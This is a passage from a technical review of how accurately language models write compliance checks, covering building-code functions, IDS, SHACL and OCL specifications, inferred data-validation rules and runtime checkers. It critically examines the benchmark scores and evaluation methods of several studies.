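| Bathroom doors don't hit furniture or fixtures | 1 of 5 |

In total, 14 of 20 runs (70%) succeeded. The two spatial rules had success rates of 60% and 20%, but with only five runs per rule, both could easily have the same underlying rate. The gap between the two parameter rules, which succeeded in all ten runs, and the two spatial rules, which succeeded in four of ten, is less likely to be due to chance.

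One of the six failures was code that still didn't compile after three attempts. The other five compiled and ran but gave wrong verdicts. Repair loops in ExKLoP produced the same pattern on much simpler rules. One of the five wrongly rejected bathroom doors that correctly opened outward. The test couldn't reveal wrongly accepted doors, because every bathroom door in the model complied, so a function that accepted every door would have passed.

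Alnuzha and Bloch then ran the successful checks on a second building model, and all of them gave correct results. These checks transferred better than most of the Munich functions, but the conditions were easier. Only checks that had already proved correct were tested again, and all the models were Revit files. The add-in also includes handwritten code that looks up a parameter under alternative names, a kind of help the slab function lacked.

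In this system, the designer's approval is the only safeguard against a wrong verdict. Alnuzha and Bloch suggest building violations into a test model and confirming that the check finds them, which requires no programming. They didn't test how reliably designers would notice a faulty check.

Another approach is to have a model work out the geometry each time a question is asked. Xiao, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM*, report that this approach was 84.3% accurate on 679 fire-safety queries.

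### Reference verdicts from a commercial checker

The correct answers in the Munich experiment came from Solibri, a commercial program that many firms use to check building models. Fuchs and colleagues ran its ready-made rule sets on the 12 buildings and extracted the objects reported as violations. An F1 of 0.40 therefore measures how closely the functions agreed with Solibri, which may apply a rule differently than a building inspector would.

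Nobody outside the company can fully examine that reading. Solihin and Eastman (2016), in *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis*, class Solibri among the "black box" tools, whose users do not know how the check works. They also explain why readings differ, drawing on the development of CORENET ePlanCheck, Singapore's national checking system. Working out what a rule meant could take 30% of the time needed to implement it, and some rules went through several revisions because the reviewers disagreed. A study they cite found that officers tend to interpret the same rule differently depending on their experience and where they work.

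For one of the 16 rules, the agent was told only that no components may be incorrectly inside a space. Solibri's version also flags spaces that don't properly touch the slab or surface below, a check that wasn't in the agent's sentence. The function found 3 of the 17 violations in the test set. Some of the 14 misses may be false accepts only under Solibri's version of the rule, and an engineer working from the same sentence might have missed them too.

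Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in interpretation between Solibri and the generated functions, and they recommend that future datasets draw on several sources of verdicts. A function may lose points where Solibri is wrong, or gain them by reproducing Solibri's mistakes, because the agent spent its training rounds trying to match Solibri's output. Differences in interpretation can't explain "Dicke" or the 55 cm steps, though, which are errors under any reading.

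Anand and colleagues used verdicts from human experts. The experts also rewrote each of ten requirements as an unambiguous sequence of conditions before a model saw it, which removed much of the room for interpretation. Agents then wrote Python checkers and repaired them against 245 labelled objects. The final score, measured on 270 other objects, is the share of relevant objects that received the correct verdict from five possible ones, with overlooked objects counted as errors.

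The average score across four models rose from 0.47, when one agent worked from the requirement alone, to 0.85, when separate agents for planning, writing and evaluating had access to the labelled examples. With the full system, GPT-5.5 reached about 0.98 and cost $4.59 per requirement. A single GPT-5.5 agent came close, reaching 0.95 when it could see its scores on the labelled objects. Working alone, the weakest model, a compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B, dropped from 0.48 to 0.17 when it could see its scores.

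These results are far better than 0.40, but the reason could be the stronger language models, the rewritten rules or the easier test. Each test model was a variation on the training model, with different objects, changed dimensions and a few unfamiliar situations, whereas the functions in the Munich study had to work on buildings from unrelated projects. Anand and colleagues also report the best-scoring version from each run, which their formula defines as the one that agrees most with the test verdicts. If they applied the formula as written, the test objects were not fully held out and the scores are somewhat too high.

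### Scores that leave out the verdict

Two other studies of building rules report numbers that look like accuracy but measure something else.

Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, had language models write Python scripts for 12 rules and ran the scripts on a house and an office building in Revit. People copied the scripts into Revit by hand. For most rules, the prompt also included the relevant Revit category or object, such as stair railings for the rule on guards, so humans did much of the binding of rule terms to Revit objects. Madireddy and colleagues considered these hints necessary because different users define the same objects differently.

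They compared eight models on five of the rules. Their "success rate" is the number of working scripts divided by the number of attempts, so a model that needs six corrections scores one in seven, or 14.3%. A script counts as working if it runs, even if its verdicts are wrong. Grok averaged 76.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.7% and ChatGPT 4.0 13.2%. All three eventually produced a working script for all five rules, so their scores differ only because of how many attempts each needed.

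Some of the verdicts look wrong. One rule requires a *required exit* to be at least 36 inches wide. The printed script checks every door in the house and reports nine as non-compliant, seven of them 30 inches wide and two less than 16. Most or all of these are probably false rejects, because the rule doesn't apply to doors that aren't required exits, such as cupboard doors. The script has dropped that condition, as happened in `pump_ignored`. Another rule requires one habitable room to be at least 120 square feet and the others at least 70. As Madireddy and colleagues describe it, the script compares every habitable room with 120, so a legal bedroom of 100 square feet would fail.

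Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, trained a model specifically for building rules. They had 732 pairs of Singapore regulations and tested industrial Python scripts, and used 664 for training and 68 for testing. From each script they kept only the skeleton, meaning the names, parameters and nesting of its classes and functions:

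```python
class Slab:
    def get_thickness(self): pass

def check_slab_thickness(slabs): pass
```

The model, Mistral 7B, first learned to imitate these skeletons. In a second stage, it wrote 16 skeletons for the same regulation, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely. With A as the set of classes and functions in the reference and B as the set in the model's answer, the main reward was the Jaccard similarity:

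R = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the reference contains three functions and the model produces two of them plus one that isn't in the reference, the reward is 0.5, because two of the four distinct functions appear in both. Invalid Python and very short answers were penalized.

The second stage reduced the number of edits needed to turn the model's structure into the reference by up to 21.3%, from 29.24 to 23.00, and reduced edits to individual tokens by up to 41.0%. The average answer still had 18.6 classes and functions that were not in the reference, down from 21.6, which leaves a lot to delete. The 21.3% depends on the starting point. Longer training by imitation alone reduced structural edits to 24.38 at best, and the final model's 22.24 is about 9% lower than that.

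Shi and colleagues report that their small model beat Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and three others, including the GLM-4.7 that Fuchs and colleagues used. On structural edits, GLM-4.7 with two examples in its prompt came close, at 23.68. The gap was much wider on names, but the small model had learned one project's naming habits, while the larger models were given at most two examples. Naming a function `CheckRuleWidth` counts as an error if the reference uses `GetLinkwayWidth`, even if both functions do the same job. Some regulations or skeletons also occur in both the training and test sets.

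The skeletons contain no working code, so a programmer cannot run them on a building. The skeleton above is the same whether the finished function looks for "Thickness" or "Dicke", and whether its lower limit is 0.30 m or 0.03 m. It could save some typing, but the errors that mattered in the Munich experiment all occur in the part that Shi and colleagues removed. They state that their reward measures the code's structure, not whether it works correctly, and suggest that later work could reward a language model when its code passes tests on building models. That would require a large collection of test cases with known correct results.

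## Data requirements written as declarative checks

The slab function in the Munich experiment missed three violations because it looked for the thickness under the wrong name and then let the slabs pass. Python allows this because whoever writes the function decides how to handle a missing value. A declarative language leaves the writer fewer decisions, because an existing, tested engine finds the objects, compares the values and reports the violations.

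Such a language also lets an audit tool reject nonexistent terms in a check before any data arrive, and it makes some faults impossible to write. The function `toggles`, in which two violations cancelled out, needs a variable that changes as the code runs, so it couldn't be written in the building language IDS, which has no variables. However, a restricted language can't express every rule, and language models have been trained on far less of it than of Python.

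### Three restricted languages

The *Information Delivery Specification* (IDS) is a standard for data about buildings from buildingSMART, the organization behind the IFC format. Van Berlo and Fischer (2023) describe an IDS file as a header followed by a list of independent specifications, each with three parts. The *metadata* give the specification's name and the IFC version, the *applicability* selects objects, such as all doors, and the *requirements* state what those objects must have. The applicability and the requirements consist of *facets*, which are conditions on an object's IFC class, its built-in attributes, its properties, its material, its code in a classification system, or the larger whole it belongs to.

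IDS leaves out design rules on purpose. It can require every window to have a property that gives its type of glass, but it can't require opaque glass in toilet windows or enough space for a wheelchair turning circle.

The *Shapes Constraint Language* (SHACL) is for graph data, which consist of statements that link one thing to another, such as "wall 7 has fire rating EI60". The web standards body W3C published it in 2017, and that version is still the official one, since W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* is a draft. A *shape* names its targets and sets conditions on their values. This one requires every wall to have a fire rating from a list of three:

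```turtle
ex:WallShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:Wall ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:fireRating ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
        sh:in ( "EI30" "EI60" "EI90" )
    ] .
```

The `sh:minCount` constraint would be easy to forget. In an example from W3C, a shape requires social security numbers to match a pattern and allows each person at most one. The engine reports a malformed number and a person with two numbers. It doesn't report a third person, who has no number, because the shape sets no minimum. Without `sh:minCount 1`, a check on fire ratings would also pass a wall that has none.

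The *Object Constraint Language* (OCL) adds rules to UML class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a system and the associations between them. An OCL rule can follow associations from one object to the next. For an employee, `self.department.manager` leads to her department and then to its manager. The wall rule takes one line:

```
context Wall inv: Set{'EI30', 'EI60', 'EI90'}->includes(self.fireRating)
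```

Railway engineers check signalling data with rules in B, a mathematical language that is also declarative.

### A fire-rating rule in IDS

Suppose a client requires every wall to have a fire rating of EI30, EI60 or EI90. The letters mean that the wall holds back flames (E) and heat (I), and the number gives the minutes. The core of the IDS file is:

```xml
<specification name="Wall fire rating" ifcVersion="IFC4">
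  <applicability minOccurs="0" maxOccurs="unbounded">
    <entity><name><simpleValue>IFCWALL</simpleValue></name></entity>
  </applicability>
  <requirements>
    <property dataType="IFCLABEL" cardinality="required">
      <propertySet><simpleValue>Pset_WallCommon</simpleValue></propertySet>
      <baseName><simpleValue>FireRating</simpleValue></baseName>
      <value>
        <xs:restriction base="xs:string">
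          <xs:enumeration value="EI30"/>
          <xs:enumeration value="EI60"/>
          <xs:enumeration value="EI90"/>
        </xs:restriction>
      </value>
    </property>
  </requirements>
</specification>
```

The names `Pset_WallCommon` and `FireRating` come from the IFC standard, not from the client's sentence. buildingSMART's *Pset_WallCommon* lists the properties that all walls share and defines the fire rating as a text label that follows the national classification, so the engine can only compare text. A wall labelled "EI 60" fails because of the space, which is how van Berlo and Fischer write their ratings. They also give load-bearing walls ratings such as REI 60, where R means that the wall keeps carrying its load. Such a wall fails too, although it holds back fire for just as long. The client probably didn't intend that, but the file is a faithful translation of the sentence.

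Missing values are less dangerous in IDS than in Python or SHACL. According to *The Property Facet*, an online lesson on IDS, the engine looks for the property set, then the property, and then compares the data type and value. A wall fails if the property is missing or empty. If a building model stored the rating under a German name, every wall would fail, and the mismatch would soon be noticed. Writing `optional` instead of `required` removes this protection, because a wall without a rating then passes.

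### Files that fail the audit and files that miss the requirement

*Ishigaki-IDS-Bench* (Kanazawa, Hidaka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write such files. Six specialists prepared 83 requirements in both Japanese and English, making 166 examples, and wrote a correct IDS file for each. The requirement is prose in 108 examples and a table in 58. In May 2026, ten models each had one attempt at every example, with no sample solutions in the prompt and no chance to repair errors.

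The scoring has two stages. First, buildingSMART's audit tool checks whether it can process the file, whether the file has the prescribed XML structure, and whether it follows the rest of the standard and uses terms that exist in IFC. Kanazawa and colleagues call the last check "Content", which is confusing because the tool doesn't compare the file with the requirement. A program does that in the second stage by comparing the file's facets with those in the specialists' file and calculating an F1 score, counting only exact matches.

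Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Content pass rate, 33.1%, with a facet F1 of only 42.2%. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the required conditions and had the best facet F1, 65.6%, but only 27.7% of its files passed the Content check.

In 44 of the examples, the model had to revise a draft. The prompt included an earlier request, one or more IDS drafts and the changes the user wanted. GPT-5.5 passed the Content check on 35 of these 44 examples (79.5%) and on 11 of the 122 where it had to write the file from scratch (9.0%). Its facet F1 was 84.8% for revisions and 58.6% for new files.

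The gap in F1 partly comes from the scoring, because the draft already contains every facet that the user didn't want to change. The gap in audit results is more informative. A draft shows the model how a valid file begins and the names and order of its elements. Outdated examples may have made these details harder to get right from memory. Van Berlo and Fischer's handbook chapter predates version 1.0 of the standard and uses `name` and `measure` where the current version has `baseName` and `dataType`. A model that learned the older names would write files that the audit tool rejects. If this is the main problem, an engineer could avoid much of it by putting one valid file in the prompt or returning the audit tool's error messages to the model, though Kanazawa and colleagues tested neither approach.

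The failures showed three tendencies. Many files were readable but broke the rules of the XML structure, the IDS standard or the IFC vocabulary. The models usually got the IFC class and built-in attributes right but often made mistakes with properties, especially the name of the property set, whether the property is required, and the allowed values. When the requirements were in prose, the models sometimes mixed up which limit belonged to which object and left out facets or added extra ones. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 77.3% with tables and 59.2% with prose.

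### Training a model against the audit tool

A month later, the same group, most of whom work for the Japanese company ONESTRUCTION, reported on a model trained for this task. Kanazawa, Hidaka and colleagues (2026), in *Ishigaki-IDS*, started from open-weight Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. They first trained them on technical documents about building data and then on about 4,000 pairs of requirements and IDS files. In a final stage, each model wrote four files per requirement, and the training favoured those with higher rewards:

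R = 0.1·s + 0.1·c + 0.8·a·F

Here s is 1 if the file passes the structure check, c is 1 if it passes the content check, a is 1 only if it passes both, and F is its facet F1 score. If the output contains no IDS file, R is 0. A file that passes both checks but concerns the wrong objects gets 0.2. A file with perfect facets gets at most 0.1 if it fails either check.

The table compares the results with those of four general models. The last column is the average facet F1 when every file that fails the audit counts as zero.

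| Model | Passes audit | Facet F1 | F1, failed files count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.277 | 0.656 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.331 | 0.422 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.259 | 0.522 | 0.236 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.223 | 0.484 | 0.209 |
| Ishigaki-IDS-8B | 0.651 | 0.359 | 0.282 |
| Ishigaki-IDS-14B | 0.753 | 0.432 | 0.392 |
| Ishigaki-IDS-32B | 0.693 | 0.456 | 0.369 |

The 8B model's pass rate rose from 0.157 before training to 0.560 after training on the example pairs and 0.651 after the final stage. Its facet F1 rose from 0.202 to 0.361 after the example pairs but barely changed in the final stage, ending at 0.359. The final stage therefore made more of the 8B model's files valid without bringing them closer to the requirements overall. The 14B model improved on both measures in that stage.

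Passing the audit is weak evidence that a file is correct. Of the 108 files from the 8B model that passed, 65 (60.2%) had a facet F1 below 0.5, and 25 matched nothing in the specialists' file. Only 14 matched completely, which is 8% of the 166 requirements. In one case, a requirement about a sidewalk needed the class `IFCPAVEMENT`, but the model wrote `IFCSLAB`. Both are real IFC classes, so the audit did not flag the error. An engine running that file would check the slabs and miss any sidewalk that was too narrow.

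Some of the low scores probably understate the files' accuracy, because two valid files can express the same requirement differently, and splitting one specification into two counts as a mismatch. Neither study ran the generated files on building models, so the files' rates of false accepts and false rejects are unknown.

Kanazawa and colleagues also timed six practitioners from outside the company. Each wrote one IDS file by hand in an editor and produced another by correcting a draft from the 8B model. The total time fell from 56 minutes to 25 (54.7%), and all six were faster with the draft. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the order of the tasks wasn't fully balanced. More importantly, participants could submit a file and learn whether it completely matched the correct one. An engineer with a new requirement has no correct file to compare with, and might have stopped at a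 draft that passed the audit and checked slabs.

### A rule that leaves out the direction of a link

A mistake can also start in the wording of the rule. Westermann, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), in *Automated Validation of Textual Constraints Against AutomationML via LLMs and SHACL*, worked with AutomationML, a format for exchanging engineering data, and had GPT-4.1 translate three of its modelling rules into SHACL. The rules concern communication networks (subnets) and the devices on them (nodes), which connect through interfaces called logical end points:

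- Every subnet and every node has exactly one logical end point.
- A logical end point may connect only to another logical end point.
- A subnet's logical end point may connect only to that of a node.

The prompt also contained a description of the data, the relevant AutomationML libraries and some example rules with correct shapes. Experts then corrected the generated shapes. The first needed only minor changes. The other two followed links in one direction only, and the third also lacked some prefix declarations, which SHACL needs to interpret abbreviated names.

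AutomationML treats a link from A to B as different from a link from B to A, but "connect" means both. In simplified form, the correction looks like this:

```turtle
# before: only links that start at this end point
sh:path ex:linkedTo

# after: links in either direction
sh:path [ sh:alternativePath ( ex:linkedTo [ sh:inversePath ex:linkedTo ] ) ]
```

The first version checks connections in only one direction, so it accepts a forbidden connection if somebody drew it from the other end. The missing prefixes would stop the engine, so a user would notice them at once, but the missing direction produces no error.

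Westermann and colleagues attribute much of the editing to imprecise rules rather than to the model. That seems fair, although an experienced AutomationML engineer would probably have known to check both directions. The study covered three rules on one small example with deliberate violations, so it doesn't show how often a shape would need correction.

### Near-perfect syntax in SHACL

In August 2026, *NL2SHACL-Bench* (Zhou, Bobet and Acosta, 2026) provided a larger test, with 240 pairs of descriptions and shapes on subjects that include chemistry, invoices and public procurement. The shapes already existed. A language model described most of them in plain language, and two annotators then corrected the descriptions. Such a description is usually more complete than a sentence in a manual. Each test prompt also listed the exact vocabulary that the shape needed and gave a worked example, so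 the models being tested had little binding to do.

Four models each translated 234 of the descriptions, and almost all of the 936 results were valid SHACL. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors of form, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes omitted a prefix declaration. Every model except Gemini occasionally used nonexistent terms such as `sh:if` and `sh:then`. These look natural to a programmer, but SHACL expresses conditions by combining `sh:or` and `sh:not`.

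Errors of meaning were more common. Some shapes left out a condition, so a rule meant for certain cases applied to every case, as in `pump_ignored`. Others omitted a data type or stopped partway along a path of several links. The models also had trouble with links that the engine must follow backwards, which was the problem in the AutomationML rules.

To find such errors, Zhou and colleagues needed to know whether a generated shape S and the reference shape S\* accept the same data. They split the question in two:

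- If every data graph that passes S also passes S\*, then S makes no false accepts.
- If every data graph that passes S\* also passes S, then S makes no false rejects.

One of their methods generates sample data from the reference shape and compares the violations reported by that shape and the model's shape. It misses some errors because the samples lack variety. If the model's shape requires a value that the rule leaves optional, the error shows up only when a sample lacks that value. Qwen3.5 added such a requirement in one case, and the samples didn't reveal it. A shape with the wrong target can also select nothing, report no violations and still match the reference's results.

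The other method translates both shapes into logic and has a theorem prover check each half. It caught the extra condition and the wrong targets, but it ran out of time on many of the procurement shapes and can't handle all of SHACL. Python has no counterpart to this method, so it is an advantage of a restricted language, at least for the shapes the prover can handle. But the method requires a correct reference shape, which an engineer with a new rule doesn't have.

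### OCL and the distance between objects

Two studies from 2026 examined OCL. One of them, *A framework for assessing the capabilities of code generation* (Delgado, Burgueño and Clarisó, 2026), compared it with Python and with Alloy, another specification language, in about 98,000 generation tasks. Almost all the Python had valid syntax, and up to 80% of it was correct. OCL and Alloy did worse on both measures. Neither language has a standard type for dates, so the models often made up date functions.

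The best of the four models tested was GPT-4o, which is long out of date. The correctness judgments are also unreliable. They came from a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and a human evaluator found that only about 70% of the OCL it approved was correct.

One of their examples shows how a wrong name affects OCL and Python differently. The rule is that a rear-end collision must involve exactly two vehicles. The model was given only a prose description of the data, and its OCL refers to a class `Accident` with a `type`. The class diagram instead has `RoadTrafficAccident` and a separate class, `RearEndCollision`, so an OCL engine that loads the diagram would reject the rule. The Python version looks for accidents whose type is "rear end collision". If the data contain "rear-end collision" instead, the function still runs but accepts every accident.

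Attarwala, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 115 rules for 13 class diagrams. They ran the generated OCL on one hand-made case that satisfied the rule and one that broke it, so a few wrong rules may have passed. The results depended heavily on how many associations the correct rule had to follow:

| Associations to follow | Rules | Correct results |
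|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 76.9% |
| 1 | 54 | 71.9% |
| 2 | 27 | 46.7% |
| 3 | 7 | 6.3% |

The last figure comes from only seven rules, but the decline is clear without it. Larger diagrams also caused more errors, with average correctness falling from about 75% for two or three classes to 38% for eight or more.

The order of the description also affected accuracy. DeepSeek V3.1 got 30 of the 115 rules right when the prompt listed the classes first and 85 when it listed the associations first. With classes first, it often left out the opening line naming the class the rule applies to. Asking the models to reconstruct the diagram as a graph before writing the rule raised GPT-5's score from 80 correct rules to 91 but lowered Llama 4 Scout's from 71 to 60.

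### Are restricted languages safer?

Language models are worse at these languages than at Python, but how much worse depends on the language and the model. By August 2026, good models had almost no trouble with SHACL syntax, while nine out of ten new IDS files written by GPT-5.5 in May still failed the audit. A file that the engine can't run takes time to fix but can't let bad data through, so the number of errors left in checks that do run matters more for safety.

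The results from Attarwala and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many faulty OCL rules an engine would catch. With the plain prompt, their six models got 277 of 690 rules wrong. Only 37 of these were logic errors, in which the rule fits the diagram but doesn't mean what was intended. Most of the others followed an association that doesn't exist, misused an operation or borrowed a function such as `trim()` from another programming language, and an OCL engine rejects most such errors before it checks any data. GPT-5 made logic errors in 8 of its 115 rules. In the older comparison by Delgado and colleagues, by contrast, at least a fifth of the Python was wrong, and hardly any of the errors were in syntax.

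IDS offers much less of this protection. An OCL engine compares each name with the diagram of one system, which may have ten classes. The IDS audit tool compares names with the vocabulary for all buildings and infrastructure, so almost any plausible wrong class is still a valid name. A project could give the audit a shorter list, with only the classes and properties that its own models use. The audit would then catch `IFCSLAB` only if the project had no slabs, but it would catch a property set that nobody on the project fills in.

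An engineer can also avoid having the model write the rare language. A rule like the one for walls fits into one row of a table, with columns for the class, the property set, the property, the data type and the allowed values. The model could fill in the row, and an ordinary program could turn it into IDS, which would remove nearly all the errors of form. The engineer would then review five cells instead of a page of XML, and could much more easily spot a sidewalk rule with "IFCSLAB" in the first cell.

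## Simulation inputs and running software checked by rules inferred from examples

In the IDS and SHACL studies, the model translated a written rule, even if the wording was loose. Engineers often don't have a complete written rule. They may know that a field has a fixed list of valid values but have never written the list down, so they give the model a sample file instead. The model then infers the missing part of the rule from the sample, existing tests, or its own assumptions about what is normal.

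Suppose a depot wants to check the vehicle types in its trip records, and last week's file contains three:

```python
sample = ["truck", "van", "bus", "van", "truck"]
allowed = set(sample)

def type_ok(vehicle_type):
    return vehicle_type in allowed

print(all(type_ok(v) for v in sample))   # True
print(type_ok("tanker"))                 # False
```

The depot also owns a tanker, which was in for repairs that week, so the last result is a false reject. If the engineer had written "a vehicle is a truck, a van, a bus or a tanker", a colleague could have compared the code with that sentence and noticed that "tanker" was missing. Without the sentence, the colleague can only compare the code with the sample, which it matches. A valid sample can show that some values are allowed, but not that all others are forbidden. A mistake in the sample can cause a false accept instead. If one record contains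 "vna", the misspelling goes on the list and the check accepts it from then on.

### Input files for a migration simulation

In *Model Input Verification of Large Scale Simulations*, Neykova and Groen (2024) ran an early test of this on Flee, a program that simulates how people flee from conflicts. Its main inputs are tables of locations, the routes between them, and border closures. Mistakes in these tables can crash a simulation or distort its results without anyone noticing. For example, Flee's developers occasionally enter the coordinates of a place with the same name in a different country.

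The checks use Pandera, a Python library for validating tables. A rule about one column takes one line:

```python
class Locations(pa.DataFrameModel):
    population: float = pa.Field(ge=0)       # 0 or more
    location_type: str = pa.Field(isin=["conflict_zone", "town", "camp"])
```

Rules that involve several columns or files need a short function, such as one that checks that every country in the closures table also appears in the locations table. Neykova and Groen's tool, FabGuard, can run the checks before a simulation or whenever somebody changes a shared file, and it lists the rows that fail.

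They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the contents of the three tables, an explanation of the simulation and some examples of Pandera checks. They then compared the constraints it inferred with 23 that an expert, Groen himself, had written. Four of the comparisons show how differently an inferred rule can turn out:

| Quantity | Expert's check | Claude's check |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | −180 to 180 | −90 to 90 |
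| Closure type | five valid types | only `country` and `camp` |
| Population | above 0 in conflict zones, towns and camps | 0 or more everywhere |
| Route distance | above 0 | 0 or more |

Claude's general knowledge corrected the expert's mistake about latitude. However, Claude's list of closure types would reject three valid types, including `links`, and its population check would accept a conflict zone with no inhabitants, where there is nobody to flee. The study also counts the change to route distance as a correction, although one of its later experiments uses the rule that distances must be positive.

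Neykova and Groen report that Claude correctly inferred 22 of the 23 constraints, 17 of them precisely. Judging by their table, the 17 seem to include two incomplete lists, one of closure types and one of location types. Excluding those lists and the weaker population check leaves 19 of the 22. Claude also proposed useful checks that the expert hadn't written, such as a warning about locations that no route reaches.

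Generating the constraints took less than an hour, but checking them took several hours. Neykova and Groen found that the constraints were often too strict because the sample data didn't contain every valid type, and someone who knew Flee had to notice what was missing.

In a separate experiment, Claude received 13 rules in words and got 11 right the first time. The other two needed small changes, such as reading a maximum flood level from the configuration file instead of fixing it in the code. Errors can go unnoticed even when the rules are stated. One rule says that each column of population shares must add up to 1. The expert's check adds up each column, but Claude's code as printed, which Neykova and Groen present as an accurate translation, adds up each row. It would reject a valid file with one column of shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for three age groups, because none of the three row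 sums is 1.

### Screening inferred rules

Researchers have since tried to filter out bad rules before anyone relies on them. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (Akella, Narayanam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first sets aside statistically unusual rows, so that the model learns from fewer mistakes like "vna". The model then proposes rules and labels each one. The system drops rules that are likely to fail as valid data change, and rules that are too specific, such as one requiring a latitude between 40.71271 and 40.71279.

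In tests with artificial errors in ten tables, this system had the best F1 in 26 of 30 comparisons with older methods. But the same small model wrote and judged the rules, and it may have accepted some odd ones. One published rule, for breast cancer data, requires the score for normal nucleoli to be lower than the score for mitoses. These are separate features of a cell sample, and there is no obvious reason why one should always be lower.

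Counting rows is a more objective way to filter proposed rules. In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary programs accept or reject each proposed constraint by counting the rows it applies to and the rows that break it. This prevents a rule from being accepted on evidence from only a few rows. The filter would still accept the rule that excludes the tanker, because the list of three vehicle types applies to every row of the sample and no row breaks it.

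*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) starts from faulty records instead of valid ones, so if the model infers a rule too narrowly, the likely error is accepting bad data rather than rejecting good data. In an example based on data from the Austrian postal service, the postal code "A-4020" is wrong because it should be just four digits. A rule that forbids "A-" followed by digits catches it but misses "A6020".

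Their system writes rules for Great Expectations, another data-checking tool, then uses four filters to remove rules that don't run, rules that miss the fault they came from or flag correct values, rules that generalize poorly (though the experiments set no minimum for this), and duplicates. When the system tested rules on the records they came from, the average F1 was 0.66. It was 0.87 for values with extra text but 0.40 for contradictions between columns, such as a postal code that doesn't belong to the city. Telling the model which column was wrong, and how, raised F1 by 0.33 on average.

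The final rule sets caught at least half of the faulty records in four of five datasets without rejecting any valid ones. However, the last filter seems to have selected rules that had no false rejects on the same data Glock and colleagues used to measure this result, so the rules would probably reject some valid records in new data. Requiring zero false rejects can also mean missing many faulty records. On the tax data, allowing six false rejects raised the share of faulty records caught by about 70 percentage points, to 99.6%.

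A simulation's metadata and documentation are often a better source of rules than a sample. *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) takes units and permitted ranges from the simulation's declared metadata and specification, and experts review the results. *INVARLLM* (2024) had already combined documents and data for industrial control systems. A language model drafted physical relationships from the documents, and a program screened them against the data. If Flee's manual or source code lists the closure types, giving Claude that list would have been the simplest way to avoid rejecting `links`.

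### Runtime checkers written from software tests

Software tests are also examples, but they include the developer's expected result. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses these tests to write checkers that run alongside a program and look for *silent failures*, in which the program does the wrong thing without crashing.

One of their examples is from ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers and stores data in a tree of nodes. A test creates a node, adds a child, removes the child and checks that the node has no children. An overly literal reading of the test would produce the rule that a node never has children. Souza and colleagues report that this mistake is made by T2C, an earlier method from *Deriving semantic checkers from tests to detect silent failures* that doesn't use a language model. The intended rule is that the node should report exactly the children that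 the program has added and not removed.

To check this, FlyCatcher keeps its own record of what the program should contain, called a *shadow state*. In simplified Python, the checker for this test looks like this:

```python
def children_checker(op, node, shadow):
    expected = shadow.setdefault(node, set())
    if op.name == "addChild":
        expected.add(op.child)
    elif op.name == "removeChild":
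        expected.discard(op.child)
    assert node.get_children() == expected
```

FlyCatcher produces a checker in three steps:

1. A language model reads the test and the code it calls, and marks the operations that change the program's state. If it overlooks one, the shadow state gradually stops matching the program.
2. The model writes the checker from the test, some related tests and five worked examples. It doesn't see the code under test in this step, because it might copy that code, faults included.
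3. FlyCatcher validates the checker and sends any error back to the model for another attempt.

FlyCatcher first validates the checker with static checks, which don't run the program. The checker must be a single method with valid syntax and at least one assertion. It may handle only operations that exist in the program and must use their full names. The dynamic checks then run the program's tests with the checker switched on. FlyCatcher rejects the checker if a test fails, if the run takes more than 30 minutes, or if the checker changes the program's state.

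Souza and colleagues tried this on 400 tests, 100 each from ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and HBase, all large Java systems for distributed computing. With Claude Sonnet 4, 334 tests led to a validated checker, at an average cost of $0.60 per test. Without feedback, only 48 did, and with feedback from the static checks alone, 190 did. When they ran each system's entire test suite, 300 checkers still raised no false alarm. The older GPT-4o produced 231 such checkers and T2C produced 88. The paper reports a 2.6-fold advantage over T2C, which matches the GPT-4o result. With Claude, the advantage is 3.4-fold.

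The tests show only that the 300 checkers don't reject normal behaviour, although the paper calls them correct. A checker that asserts only that true is true would presumably pass too. To test whether the checkers detect faults, Souza and colleagues made mutants of ZooKeeper, each with one small deliberate fault. In 1,822 mutants, the original tests ran the altered code but missed the fault. The checkers caught 26 of these faults, or 1.4%.

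That figure makes the checkers look worse than they are. The researchers inspected 30 of the missed mutants. Of these, 18 behaved exactly like the original program, so they had no fault to catch, and the tests never triggered the fault in the other 12. T2C caught 5 of the 26 mutants that FlyCatcher caught, but the researchers didn't run it on the ones FlyCatcher missed, so the paper's claim that FlyCatcher finds 5.2 times as many isn't a fair comparison.

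False alarms in service may be a bigger problem than the paper suggests. Souza and colleagues ran ZooKeeper on five machines with simulated network faults, for five minutes per checker. The checkers ran 5.5 million times and failed 169 times, which the paper counts as a false-alarm rate of 0.003%. But only about 35 of the 80 checkers were active, and their runs total just under three hours, so there was roughly one alarm per minute. If all the checkers ran together, an operator might get 169 alarms in five minutes. The alarms may all come from one or two bad checkers, which would be easy to switch off, but the paper doesn't break them down by checker. Cassandra's checkers raised no alarms in 37,600 calls.

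### Ranges that a model finds plausible

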